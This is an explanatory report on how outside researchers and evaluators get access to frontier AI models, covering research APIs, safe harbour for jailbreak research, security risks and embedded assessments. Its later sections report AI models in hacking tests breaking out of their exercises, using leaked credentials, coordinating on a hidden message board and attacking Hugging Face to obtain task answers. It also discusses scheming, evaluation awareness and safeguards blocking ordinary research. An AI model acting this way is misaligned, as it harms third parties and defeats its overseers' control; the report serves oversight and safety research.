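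Bucknall and Trager's sample is biased because they began with papers from five organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and then added papers that cited those. This probably exaggerates the share of research done inside companies, and it leaves out most work on topics such as education or copyright. The sample also omits projects that researchers gave up, because it includes only finished papers.

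Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all of them academics, said that access helped determine which projects they took on. One wanted to study how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour but could not do so without a practical way to fine-tune. Eight complained that they knew too little about the models they used. In one published case, a researcher attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned from several sources that the model had never had that training.

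Bucknall and Trager proposed that developers build a "research API", a separate or extended version of the service they sell to customers. It would have five main functions:

| Function | What researchers would use it for |
|---|---|
| Information on the model's size, training data and fine-tuning | Explaining why a model behaves as it does |
| Logits and a choice of sampling methods | Measuring performance; seeing the full range of a model's behaviour |
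| Old versions that stay available | Repeating experiments; comparing new models with old ones |
| Fine-tuning, with details of the method | Bringing out hidden abilities; studying the effects of training |
| Families of models that differ in one respect, such as size | Finding out what causes an ability |

This is close to the AL2 level that Charnock and colleagues proposed in 2026, although AL2 does not include old versions or model families. Bucknall and Trager left out any way to inspect or change a model's internals. They considered such access too sensitive, partly because someone with full access to the activations could approximate the weights, and they thought the methods that use it were still immature. The proposal therefore helped interpretability researchers least, even though they had told Bucknall and Trager that they needed almost complete access.

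Under Bucknall and Trager's plan, a large group of researchers would have shallow access, and those the developer had more reason to trust would have deeper access. A board separate from the developer's research could weigh each project's benefits against its drawbacks. Researchers who saw sensitive details might have to sign confidentiality agreements, and Bucknall and Trager accept that this could stop them from publishing some results. That is a serious drawback for academics, who usually want access in order to publish.

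Developers adopted parts of this unevenly. *AI labs can boost external safety research*, a survey from July 2024, reports that OpenAI offered fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 and let some academics fine-tune GPT-4. Google had given outsiders no fine-tuning or deeper access to its frontier models, and Anthropic had given such access to only one researcher. A year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025), Anthropic's standard usage policies still applied to researchers who received its free API credit. They could therefore break the rules by trying to bypass the model's safeguards, even in a safety study.

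### The safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues, a group of 23 that included computer scientists and lawyers, reviewed the policies of seven developers. The terms of service at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others banned many standard methods of safety research, such as jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). A company could close a researcher's account for using these methods, often without giving a reason or hearing an appeal, and could in principle sue the researcher. The group wanted to remove these risks.

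Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney suspended the most, and it repeatedly suspended the artist who reported its plagiarism problem, each time without a refund. Longpre and colleagues withheld the details of most other cases to protect the researchers. They also say that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. Their account of how researchers reacted comes from informal talks with colleagues. It is good evidence that some people avoided risky topics or kept findings to themselves, but not of how many did.

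They asked developers to make two promises. The first was a legal safe harbour, under which the company would not sue anyone who did research in good faith and followed its rules for reporting flaws. Two American laws worried them most. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits over bypassing technical locks on copyrighted material. The company would treat the research as authorised under the first law, make no claim under the second, and waive any of its own terms that prohibited the work. If somebody else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

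In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep them confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), and leave other people's data alone. Meta and Anthropic already protected some security research, but they reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues thought this defeated the purpose, since a company could withdraw protection from anyone who embarrassed it. Under their own proposal, too, protection would be limited, because a company's promise not to sue cannot prevent a criminal prosecution. Someone testing whether an image generator will produce illegal pictures would still need the government to protect them from prosecution.

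The second promise was a **technical safe harbour**, which protects the researcher's account. A company would try not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, would offer an appeal when it suspended one, and would restore any it had suspended by mistake. It would also have independent reviewers consider applications for research access, and would not reject work because it went against the company's interests. Both promises protect people using the access they already have, but neither gives them a deeper view of the model.

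Before the paper came out, OpenAI saw a draft and extended its existing safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still unclear. In a blog post of the same title, they add that Cohere, a Canadian developer, allowed adversarial attacks on its API but made no explicit legal promise. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported that none of the seven developers yet offered comprehensive protection.

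The proposal has since grown into a plan for reporting flaws in general. Many jailbreaks work on several companies' models, so a researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) therefore calls for shared infrastructure that passes each report to everyone affected, and for legal protection for researchers. Software companies already reward people who find flaws in their products. According to a 2025 talk on the same proposals, Google paid such people $12 million in one year, but most flaws specific to AI earned the finder neither money nor legal protection.

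In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a firm that runs reward programmes for people who find security flaws, announced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against researchers and to support those whom third parties sue. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control over their own programmes. OpenAI selects the members of its red-teaming network and commissions their work, which for some is as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish the flaws they find but asks to coordinate the timing. HackerOne's framework is voluntary and covers mainly the legal half of the proposal, so researchers protected from lawsuits could still lose their accounts.

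### Parity between company staff and outside researchers

Safety researchers also use frontier models as tools, for example to write code and analyse results. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum essay from June 2026, argues that outsiders will soon fall behind because AI companies' staff have better models. It calls this difference in access a "model access gap", and a small gap "model access parity".

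The essay lists five possible causes of the gap, from most to least serious. A developer might never release its best model, or might use it internally for months before releasing it. The public version might have safeguards that staff can avoid. Outsiders might be unable to afford to use the model as much as staff do, or staff might be able to fine-tune it for their own tasks.

The argument about delay depends on how fast AI improves. Let U(t) be the factor by which the best internal model speeds up research at time t. If outsiders get each model δ months late, the staff's advantage is

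U(t) / U(t − δ).

If U grows by the same percentage every month, this ratio stays constant, and a three-month delay hurts outsiders no more in 2029 than it does today. The essay assumes that the growth rate will rise, using a forecast in which AI speeds up software research 2.8 times by June 2028 and 84 times by February 2029. With a three-month delay, outsiders would have a speed-up of about 2 on the first date and 9 on the second, so the staff's advantage would grow from a factor of 1.4 to about 9. On this basis, the essay suggests that parity might be worth more than a tenfold increase in the number of people at outside organisations.

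These figures depend on the forecast's accuracy, and according to the essay they probably overstate the gap, because outsiders do less software research. The essay also raised the possibility that the models of mid-2026 would be the last that developers sold widely. Its author later put the chance of this at perhaps 10%, and developers have since released newer models. Still, a fixed delay matters more if progress accelerates, and researchers can prepare for that without believing that progress will speed up 84 times.

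The essay played down safeguards as a cause of the gap, but several researchers disagreed in their replies. One said that cyber safeguards had become a huge problem for work on controlling AI systems. Another, at Forethought, a research organisation, said that Claude Fable, then Anthropic's newest public model, often blocked ordinary strategy research. A third, however, had used Fable for about two million tokens of interpretability work without difficulty. Apollo Research did not then have a version of Fable without the filters on AI research, whereas OpenAI had given METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards for pre-release testing. These are anecdotes from one discussion, but they suggest that safeguards can obstruct AI safety research.

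Parity would not meet all the needs that Bucknall and Trager found. Another reply distinguished using AI to speed up work from studying AI itself, which requires fine-tuning and access to the internals. A group could have the same coding assistant as Anthropic's staff and still be unable to see the model's activations. The argument also does not necessarily lead to wide access. The essay lists many possible recipients, including academic laboratories, forecasters and grantmakers, but it allows that three to five organisations might account for most of the benefit. A developer could therefore accept the whole argument and give access only to METR and a few others.

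### Proposals for a shared facility

At a shared facility, someone other than the developer would decide who is admitted. Proposals for such a facility differ mainly in how much control they would take from the developer.

In the simplest version, from Longpre and colleagues, developers would let universities, nonprofits or NAIRR, the American scheme for sharing computing resources, decide who counts as a legitimate researcher. Each institution would receive its own API keys, admit its own people and answer for any misuse traced to those keys. The models would stay on the developers' servers, and some of the funding already exists because developers donate credits through NAIRR. The University of Michigan has already acted as a trusted intermediary of this kind, for research on Meta's user data. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could choose only a few partners and leave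 out its critics, so they suggest that NAIRR help to choose the partners.

Bucknall and Trager discuss an independent body that would stand between developers and researchers. It could review requests for deeper access, like the "Foundation Models Review Board" that Stanford researchers proposed in 2022, or host joint safety research by companies and universities. They also mention technical ways for researchers to test a model without having a copy of it. In one, from the nonprofit OpenMined, a researcher writes her test on a mock version of the system and then sends the code to run on the real one. They leave open who would pay for the body, and they warn that if leading companies ran it jointly, it could break competition law or entrench their power.

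Harrington and Vermeulen want policymakers to create an independently mediated access programme. Their closest existing example is Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which allows researchers to request data from very large online platforms to study risks to society. The nonprofits AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics have used it to ask Microsoft for data on how the public uses its Copilot assistant. A similar programme for AI models could give researchers usage data that companies now keep private. But admission would depend heavily on the definition of a researcher. EU law ties the term to organisations whose main purpose is research or teaching, and Harrington and Vermeulen note that this may exclude groups that also campaign.

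The US Census Bureau lets approved researchers analyse confidential records in secure centres, many of them at universities, and checks the results before releasing them. A centre for frontier models could admit researchers in much the same way, project by project. Providing the models would be harder. If the centre kept its own copy of the weights, it would need expensive chips to run them and would become a target for thieves. Connecting to the developer's servers would be cheaper and safer, but the developer could cut the connection. NDIF, the service at Northeastern University, avoids this choice only because the models it runs are already public.

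### Vetting, cost and open-weight models

Wide access could mean thousands of users, and some people would pose as researchers to get help with an attack. Longpre and colleagues reply that a legal safe harbour needs no list of approved people because it protects conduct, and anyone who breaks the law or ignores the reporting rules loses the protection. This works for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for decisions about accounts. If a company leaves an account open because the user may be a researcher, and she turns out to be an attacker, the harm has already happened. Vetting by universities handles this better, though a university held responsible for every misuse may approve only its safest projects.

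Developers have begun to vet outsiders in at least one field. According to a reply to *Model access for third-parties*, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program take applications from organisations that need fewer restrictions for security work. The commenter knew of nothing similar for safeguards on AI research. More selective vetting would also require better evidence about which functions are dangerous. Kembery and colleagues point out that experts have little data on how much each kind of access adds to the risks or benefits, and suggest that evaluators measure this by testing the same model under different kinds of access. Reading log-probabilities may need much lighter checks than fine-tuning a model without safeguards.

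The cost depends on the depth of access. A thousand projects the size of Princeton's $40,000 study of AI agents would cost $40 million at customer prices, which is a lot for a university but not for the largest developers. According to the parity essay, philanthropists could cover much larger bills if developers sold access without a markup. Staff time may be harder to find than money. Some applicants to existing programmes never received an answer, which Longpre and colleagues attribute partly to a backlog and too few staff to handle it. A research API with fine-tuning would also need its own security, and keeping old models available would take up computing power that the developer could use for new ones.

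Open-weight models are the cheapest alternative and are enough for a lot of research. In 2023, the researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed said that most interpretability work used very small models, because the methods were too immature for large ones. But the best open models of the time limited other projects. One researcher wanted to study how a model keeps track of a variable, such as when a user says that x stands for a certain word, but the open models were not reliable enough at the task to be worth examining. This is much less of a problem now that the best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones, at least on cyber skills. A group developing a new way to read activations can generally start with an open model.

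A university or nonprofit cannot use an open model to check a claim about a particular closed product. When ChatGPT refuses a request, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter, and Longpre and colleagues note that an outsider often cannot tell which. An open model from another company has different training, filters and users, so testing it won't show what caused ChatGPT's refusal.

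## The developers' case for restricting access

Developers have mostly given access to a few organisations that they know and have under contract. They argue that serious testing involves material that could do harm if it leaked, such as a version of the model without safeguards, and that few organisations have the skill and security to handle it. They rarely argue that outside testing is useless. According to the industry's own Frontier Model Forum (2025), developers may bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to give useful results, depending on the model, its intended use, the risk and the assessors' qualifications.

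### Why developers prefer a few assessors

Every organisation with sensitive access is another place from which something could leak. Suppose that each has a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, and that the leaks are independent of each other. The chance of at least one leak among n organisations is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^n,

which is about 10% for five organisations and 87% for a hundred. The 2% is invented, but the total rises with n whatever the figure. For some kinds of leak, once is enough. A developer can cancel a stolen password, but it cannot recall a model file that people have already copied.

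A contract also lets the developer reduce the risk of misuse beforehand by checking an assessor's security and staff, limiting what each person sees, and ending access when the test is over. With hundreds of researchers, the developer would have to rely mostly on general rules and would often learn of misuse only afterwards, a weakness the safe harbour proposal shares.

Skill matters too, because poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Each new team also takes up engineers' time answering its questions. A month with one experienced team may be more useful than a day each with twenty beginners. This argument is weaker for flaws in public products, where people with no special access have found many, but it is fair for work such as reading the records of a training run.

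METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in the first half of 2026, is probably the best example of what a trusted assessor can do. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and gave it unpublished information, including how their staff used those models. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. The four competitors seem very unlikely to give the same information to several hundred university groups.

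### OpenAI's rules for outside assessors

OpenAI said in November 2025 that its work with outsiders takes three forms. The first is independent evaluation, in which an outside team uses its own methods to answer a question, such as whether a model can plan laboratory work. The second is methodology review, like the one for gpt-oss. The third is expert probing, in which specialists record their judgements in a survey.

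By default, OpenAI gives these outsiders the model it intends to release and the information that goes with it. It gives deeper access only when a test needs it. Teams working on hacking and biology, for instance, received versions with and without safeguards. Several other teams could read the model's raw reasoning to look for signs of sandbagging. All assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews their work before they publish it. It offers to pay all of them, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the result.

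Giving people only the access they need is an ordinary security principle. It works well when an evaluator knows in advance what she is looking for, but less well when she is exploring. She might notice something odd in a model's answers and want to look at its activations, but be unable to show that she needs them until she has seen them. OpenAI also decides what counts as a need.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a plan for longer and deeper assessments that don't have to coincide with a release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test*, explains the two definitions behind it. A safety claim is a specific statement about a model that evidence can test, and it should name the risks and conditions it covers. A safety case combines such claims into a structured argument that the company is managing the risks of an activity adequately. It should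 also state its assumptions and the risk that remains. Darth Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей*, describes all four areas in which OpenAI wants outside help:

| Area | What assessors would try to find out |
|---|---|
| Safety cases | Whether the evidence supports the company's claims about training, testing and use; whether staff kept to the stated conditions; whether training rewards deception, sabotage or getting round restrictions |
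| Safeguards | With grey-box access, whether the filters resist jailbreaks and block help with hacking and biological weapons; how well the company monitors for misaligned behaviour |
| Capability and misalignment tests | Whether OpenAI's tests are sound, including those for chemical and biological threats, hacking, and AI that improves itself |
| Serious incidents | What happened when a model went badly wrong, as in the Hugging Face break-in |

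The plan also has seven principles. The two sides agree the scope beforehand and record the safety claims that the assessors will test. Access is proportionate to the task and respects intellectual property limits. Assessors are open about their methods and must show that they are competent and independent. They protect confidential information, recommend practical repairs and publish responsibly, which includes giving the company time to fix a problem first. Jornal Económico's *OpenAI defende avaliações independentes da segurança da IA* (2026) quotes the aim as meaningful scrutiny that also protects sensitive information.

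The plan covers much more than the tests of 2025, since assessors could now examine how OpenAI trains its models and how it responds to failures. But an assessment built around the company's own claims may miss risks those claims don't cover. OpenAI seems aware of this, as it says assessors should be able to find risks it has overlooked. The safety cases are also at an early stage, so for now assessors would be checking arguments that OpenAI knows are incomplete. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an aspiration and says it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

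OpenAI went further in November with its four embedded assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for a secure on-site environment and rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. In a year, the company had greatly increased how much an assessor could see, but it still chose the assessors itself.

### Seven security risks

The most detailed account of what could go wrong comes from a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. Hurel and colleagues drew on three workshops in late 2025 and the views of 39 experts, some of them from frontier developers. Google funded the project and had an interest in the result, because it decides who may test its own models. But the people thanked in the report also include Robert Trager, Esme Harrington and Mathias Vermeulen, who have all written in favour of more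 access for outsiders.

Two of the seven risks involve copying. Model theft means getting a working copy of the model, either by taking the weights or by distillation, which is training a new model on the old one's answers. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese developer DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models by sending them huge numbers of queries. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about how a developer trained a model to build a similar one. For example, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing details of the company's systems for training AI.

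Two more categories involve the model's behaviour. In model manipulation, somebody changes the model itself, for example by corrupting its training data or removing its safety controls, and the change affects everyone who uses it afterwards. A jailbreak or safety bypass gets past the model's safeguards without changing the model. This category includes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or email that the model will read. Researchers found in 2025 that such an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal private files.

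The other three risks exist in any office. Accidental exposure happens when someone misconfigures a system or sends a file to the wrong place. Credential compromise is the theft of a password or access key. Access persistence means an evaluator's access continues after the work has ended, so an intruder can keep using it. Hurel and colleagues treat weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible outcome of the other risks.

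Hurel and colleagues say that their examples don't necessarily come from evaluations, and very few do. Most involve customers, employees, suppliers and contractors. Only the leak of Meta's LLaMA model began with a developer giving outside researchers access to study a model.

The taskforce rated how far each type of access would contribute to each risk. A dash means that the risk did not apply.

| Type of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Persistence |
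|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries and reading outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
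| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

A "high" rating means that the attack would be much harder without that type of access. The ratings do not measure how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Changing the model's internals ranks as the most dangerous type of access, with four high ratings. Sending queries and seeing evaluation results rank as the least dangerous overall.

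Some of the risk ratings are weak grounds for keeping evaluators out. Queries get a high rating for jailbreak risk, but anyone with an account can already send queries. Evaluators add to the risk only if they can do something customers cannot, such as read log-probabilities or raw reasoning, both of which could help somebody distil the model.

The row for reading internals also combines kinds of access with very different theft risks. It includes copying the weights, which is itself theft, and viewing a few activations through a controlled interface, which would help a thief much less. Viewing activations still carries some risk, since Bucknall and Trager warned that full access to them might let someone approximate the weights. But a developer who refused all internal access because the row is rated "high" for theft would be treating researchers who view a few activations as if they had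 a copy of the weights.

### Theft, dangerous capabilities and trade secrets

Arguments for restricting access often treat three harms with different causes as one. Theft of a model is the most permanent. It usually requires the weights, and few evaluators need their own copy. If the weights stay on the developer's servers, admitting another twenty universities doesn't create more copies to steal.

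Dangerous capabilities can spread without anyone stealing the model. A virologist testing a helpful-only model could ask it for help with a real pathogen, and so could anyone who stole her login. Neither would need access to the model's internals. The risk depends on who the user is, what they ask and whether anyone is watching, so vetting and monitoring are more useful than hiding the activations. A researcher who studies the activations of the ordinary public version would need much less checking for this risk, although her access is "deeper" by the usual definition.

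Trade secrets include how a company designs and trains its models and when it plans to release them. An assessor who has learned a training method still knows it when her contract ends, so the developer has to rely on confidentiality agreements, on limiting who learns what, and perhaps on a delay before she can work for a rival. If a secret leaks, the company bears most of the loss. Others could also be harmed if the secret helped a less careful developer catch up, but a company cannot credibly cite the danger of biological weapons as a reason for withholding a release date.

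Many academic projects pose few of the risks that developers cite for restricting access. A group that wants log-probabilities from a public model, or an old version to repeat an experiment, needs neither the weights nor a model without safeguards, and it may learn no secrets. The main concern is distillation, which the developer can reduce by limiting queries. The case for limiting access to a few vetted assessors is much stronger for helpful-only models and training records than for most of the research API that Bucknall and Trager proposed.

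### Leaks and stolen access

The worst known leak from research access happened in early 2023. Meta gave its new LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues blame human and technical errors and inadequate protection. Approving the researchers did not prevent the leak, and Meta could no longer control who had the model.

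This is good evidence against sending researchers the weights, but weaker evidence against letting them study a model on the developer's own servers, where they would have no file to pass on. It also shows little about how much harm a leak would do, because Meta deliberately published the weights of later models. A leak of today's strongest closed models could be far more serious because they are much better at hacking.

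Keeping the weights on a server doesn't rule out theft. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered part of a commercial language model through its ordinary interface. Hurel and colleagues cite this among their evidence for the risk of theft by query. The finding supports the developers' case because it shows that a seemingly harmless service can reveal something about the weights. However, the recovered part was not a working copy of the model, and the attack used an interface open to customers, so limiting the number of evaluators would not have stopped it.

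METR's two incidents in 2026 are more relevant to evaluators in general. According to METR (2026), a researcher there ran a home-made application on a personal cloud server in March. A bug disabled the login without warning, which left the server open to the internet for several days. An intruder stole a key for using public models and, over three weeks, used about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given METR for free. METR didn't notice sooner partly because its tests normally use enormous numbers of tokens, and partly because it wasn't being billed.

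In May, METR received a warning that hackers were targeting it. They seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They searched METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff. At about the same time, METR had accidentally left a way into a database of unpublished test results. The database should have held only material from public models, but someone had mistakenly added some sensitive model data. An outside security researcher found the flaw and reported it. The hackers had briefly tried the same service, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or taken anything private.

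METR sorts its information into four classes, from least to most sensitive: published material, work on public models, access to unreleased models or models without safeguards, and secrets such as training methods and release dates. The key stolen in March belonged to the second class, and the data at risk in May to the third. METR believes that no attacker obtained anything from the two most sensitive classes, and says it regarded both incidents as near-misses.

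The May incident is the developers' best argument from recent events. METR is among the most experienced evaluators and had earned an outside security certificate for its controls, yet it put sensitive data in the wrong database just as hackers were searching its systems. A university group with no security staff would probably do worse. The March theft is less relevant to deep access, because the researcher had none and the key worked only for models the public could already use. A spending cap would have kept the loss small.

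### Tests that reached the real internet

In two other cases, the model itself went beyond the limits of the test. AISI started a hacking exercise on 25 July 2026 in which models had to break into simulated networks. It had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work and given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. OpenAI (2026) reports that AISI later counted 19 events in which models went outside the exercise.

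Two of the 19 events involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model opened accounts with real internet services and used an access credential that another developer's agent had left in public view. It also made a server holding attack code reachable from the public internet, though the set-up did not work and nobody seems to have connected to it. The others involved a different company's models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* confirms that its Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions in AISI's testing.

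AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the start, and contained the activity within about an hour. It had told the models which networks they could attack, but not what they were allowed to do on the open internet. AISI thinks this may have contributed to the incident.

The models at Irregular were not supposed to have internet access, and Irregular had told them so, but someone had set up the test environment wrongly. The made-up name of a target in one exercise matched a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into that site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. It then found and used login details for the site. OpenAI says the model used only a basic weakness and did nothing sophisticated to escape. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's data, but had not finished its audit when OpenAI published this account in August.

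Anthropic searched its own past hacking tests for similar behaviour and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. It traced this to a mistake in the set-up of a third-party test environment. Anthropic's models, too, were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, so that testers could see what the models could do.

These incidents harmed outsiders or came close to it, which neither of METR's did, but they involved no leak, stolen model or exposed trade secret. RUSI's table does not really cover them, because Hurel and colleagues concentrated on what people might do with access and largely set aside misbehaviour by the model. The table's row for tools and connections is rated high because of hidden ways back into a system, and it does not mention that the model might use the connection to attack somebody else.

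The evaluators in these tests also had fairly shallow access by the usual definition. Charnock and colleagues classify switching off the classifiers as AL1, their lowest access level, and the evaluators didn't need to see inside the models to run the exercises. A model that can hack is dangerous when its safeguards are off and it can reach the internet, however little the tester knows about its weights. A developer could therefore be cautious about these tests but fairly relaxed about letting other researchers read activations.

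The problem also arises in internal testing. Shortly before, OpenAI's models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face. No third party was running that test, so doing all such testing internally would not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI responded by promising to review how it agrees the conditions of outside tests, and Anthropic planned to ask METR for an independent review. Neither company proposed to stop using outside testers.

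### Risks that remain hypothetical

Of these incidents, only the LLaMA leak came from giving outsiders a model's weights. Most of the rest came from ordinary errors, such as a broken login page, data in the wrong database or a badly configured network. AISI's case was slightly different, because it had chosen to connect the models to the internet but had given them incomplete instructions. Deep access didn't make any of these errors more likely, but it would have made some of them more harmful. For example, if METR's misplaced data had included details of how a company trains its models, the near-miss in May would have put trade secrets at risk too.

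No evaluator is publicly known to have stolen a closed model's weights, planted a hidden behaviour in a model, or passed a training method to a rival or a foreign government, though RUSI lists all three as risks. Hurel and colleagues say that some of the threats they list are hypothetical, based on how current models are built, and that it is hard to tell which ones because companies publish little about their incidents.

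This lack of cases is not very reassuring, because so few outsiders have had deep access. If ten organisations had worked with a developer's most sensitive material and none had leaked anything, the chance of a leak for each could still be as high as 26%. At that rate, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the ten leaked, since (1 − 0.26)^10 ≈ 0.05, which is too high to rule out. Developers are right that they cannot infer safety from the record so far, but they also have little evidence that deep access for evaluators has caused the harms they fear.

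Having only a few assessors also carries a risk. METR has held unpublished information from four competing developers, so one successful attack on it might expose secrets from all of them. The simple calculation in favour of fewer organisations assumes that each leak does the same damage. If a hundred groups could each see only a little, there would probably be more leaks, but most would be minor. The hackers who targeted METR may have recognised that an organisation with access to several companies' models is an obvious place to look for one.

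Hurel and colleagues conclude that access needs protection suited to each kind of test, and they reject a blanket restriction. Their conclusion is compatible with vetting applicants and with limiting the most dangerous versions of a model to very few people. But it does not mean the developer should do the vetting, since a government body or a university could also check an applicant's security and would have less reason to turn away a critic. When a company refuses access on security grounds and keeps its reasons secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it was worried about a leak or about what the researcher might find.

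## The case for evaluators working inside the companies

An evaluator who works in a developer's office, on the developer's laptops, has little need to keep sensitive material on her own servers. She can also see things that no API exposes, such as training records and how staff respond when a model misbehaves. For these reasons, Charnock and colleagues argue that embedded evaluators could examine more while the developer kept tighter control of security. In September 2026 they recommended that developers start embedded evaluations immediately, beginning with how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what it permits those agents to do, and whether its models are aligned.

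### What a test before release misses

Apollo Research argues that testing the final checkpoint is not enough. One reason is the risk from internal use before release, when a model might start a rogue deployment or "poison its successor" by tampering with the next model while the company is building it. Another is that many risks depend on the company as much as on the model. An outsider with an API key cannot find out whether the company's monitors cover every internal use of a model, or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm.

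The remaining reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and change its behaviour accordingly. Apollo Research (2026) explained in May that a deceptive model that recognised it was being tested could appear harmless to evaluators and then act differently in real use. More tests of the same kind would not help much, because the model could recognise them too.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a scheming model might be easier to catch earlier in training. Such a model escapes detection only if it judges well when to misbehave and its developers cannot follow its reasoning closely enough to predict what it would do in other situations. Early in training, one or both of these conditions may not hold. An early checkpoint might write openly about gaming its training to protect its own goals, while the final model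 has the same goals but no longer mentions them.

Developers could produce this result by accident. Staff might notice alarming reasoning traces and train the model on examples with more acceptable ones. The traces improve, something else alarming appears, and they do it again. Each repair may be sensible, but after enough rounds the traces will look clean whether or not the problem has gone. An evaluator who sees only the finished model cannot tell whether it has. She would need to study records of what the staff saw and how they responded, which Apollo calls a process review. Apollo also proposes testing intermediate checkpoints and inspecting the training data.

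The number of checkpoints an evaluator can test matters. Suppose a bad tendency is visible for an unbroken tenth of a training run, somewhere in the middle, and then disappears from view. A test of the last checkpoint will miss it. Five evenly spaced checkpoints have about a 50% chance of including one that shows it, and ten are enough to guarantee one. This assumes that the evaluator recognises the tendency when she sees it and that nobody has left out the revealing checkpoint, so it also matters who chooses the checkpoints.

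Apollo thinks outsiders should do this work because developers have little commercial reason to do it thoroughly. Developers already study their training runs, but mainly to fix faults that make the product worse, and a hidden tendency to scheme might not make it worse. Even a careful internal study would not convince many people if the evidence had to stay secret. This work is also easier to accommodate than tests before release, because evaluators can do it while training continues and need not delay the launch.

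Apollo says it is very unsure whether scheming is much easier to detect during training, and in July it knew of no case of a model scheming in this sense outside experiments. It also hopes to carry out such assessments itself. The argument about company procedures has stronger support, because an example appeared in the same month.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, has assembled a timeline, much of it from OpenAI's own statements.

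The trouble began about two months earlier, when models in training found a way to reach the internet without permission. From 12 May, agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages on an improvised message board. According to Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the board in late May, but the company did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, staff connected suspicious activity to a hacking evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the message board, and resumed its hacking evaluations three days later.

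The agents found another way to communicate and got back onto the internet. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and around 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The attack lasted a weekend and involved more than 17,000 actions. The agents stole internal credentials and copied private code. Jackson and Ford say the agents were trying to get the answers to the task OpenAI was testing them on. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had announced the attack and reported it to the police.

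No test of a finished model could have prevented this, since the models were still in development. But the incident is weaker evidence that embedded evaluators would have prevented it, because OpenAI's staff had full access and saw several warning signs without grasping how serious they were. Outsiders might have made the same mistake, or they might have done better because looking for such signs would have been their whole job and they would have had no training schedule to meet.

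METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, investigated afterwards. METR read thousands of logs and used laptops that OpenAI supplied, so it had something like embedded access, but only after the damage was done.

### The pledges of September 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both finished models and the processes that train them. He saw this as the key to verifying any agreement on the pace of AI development, because rivals could not otherwise know whether a company was keeping its word. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access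 without waiting for other developers to do the same.

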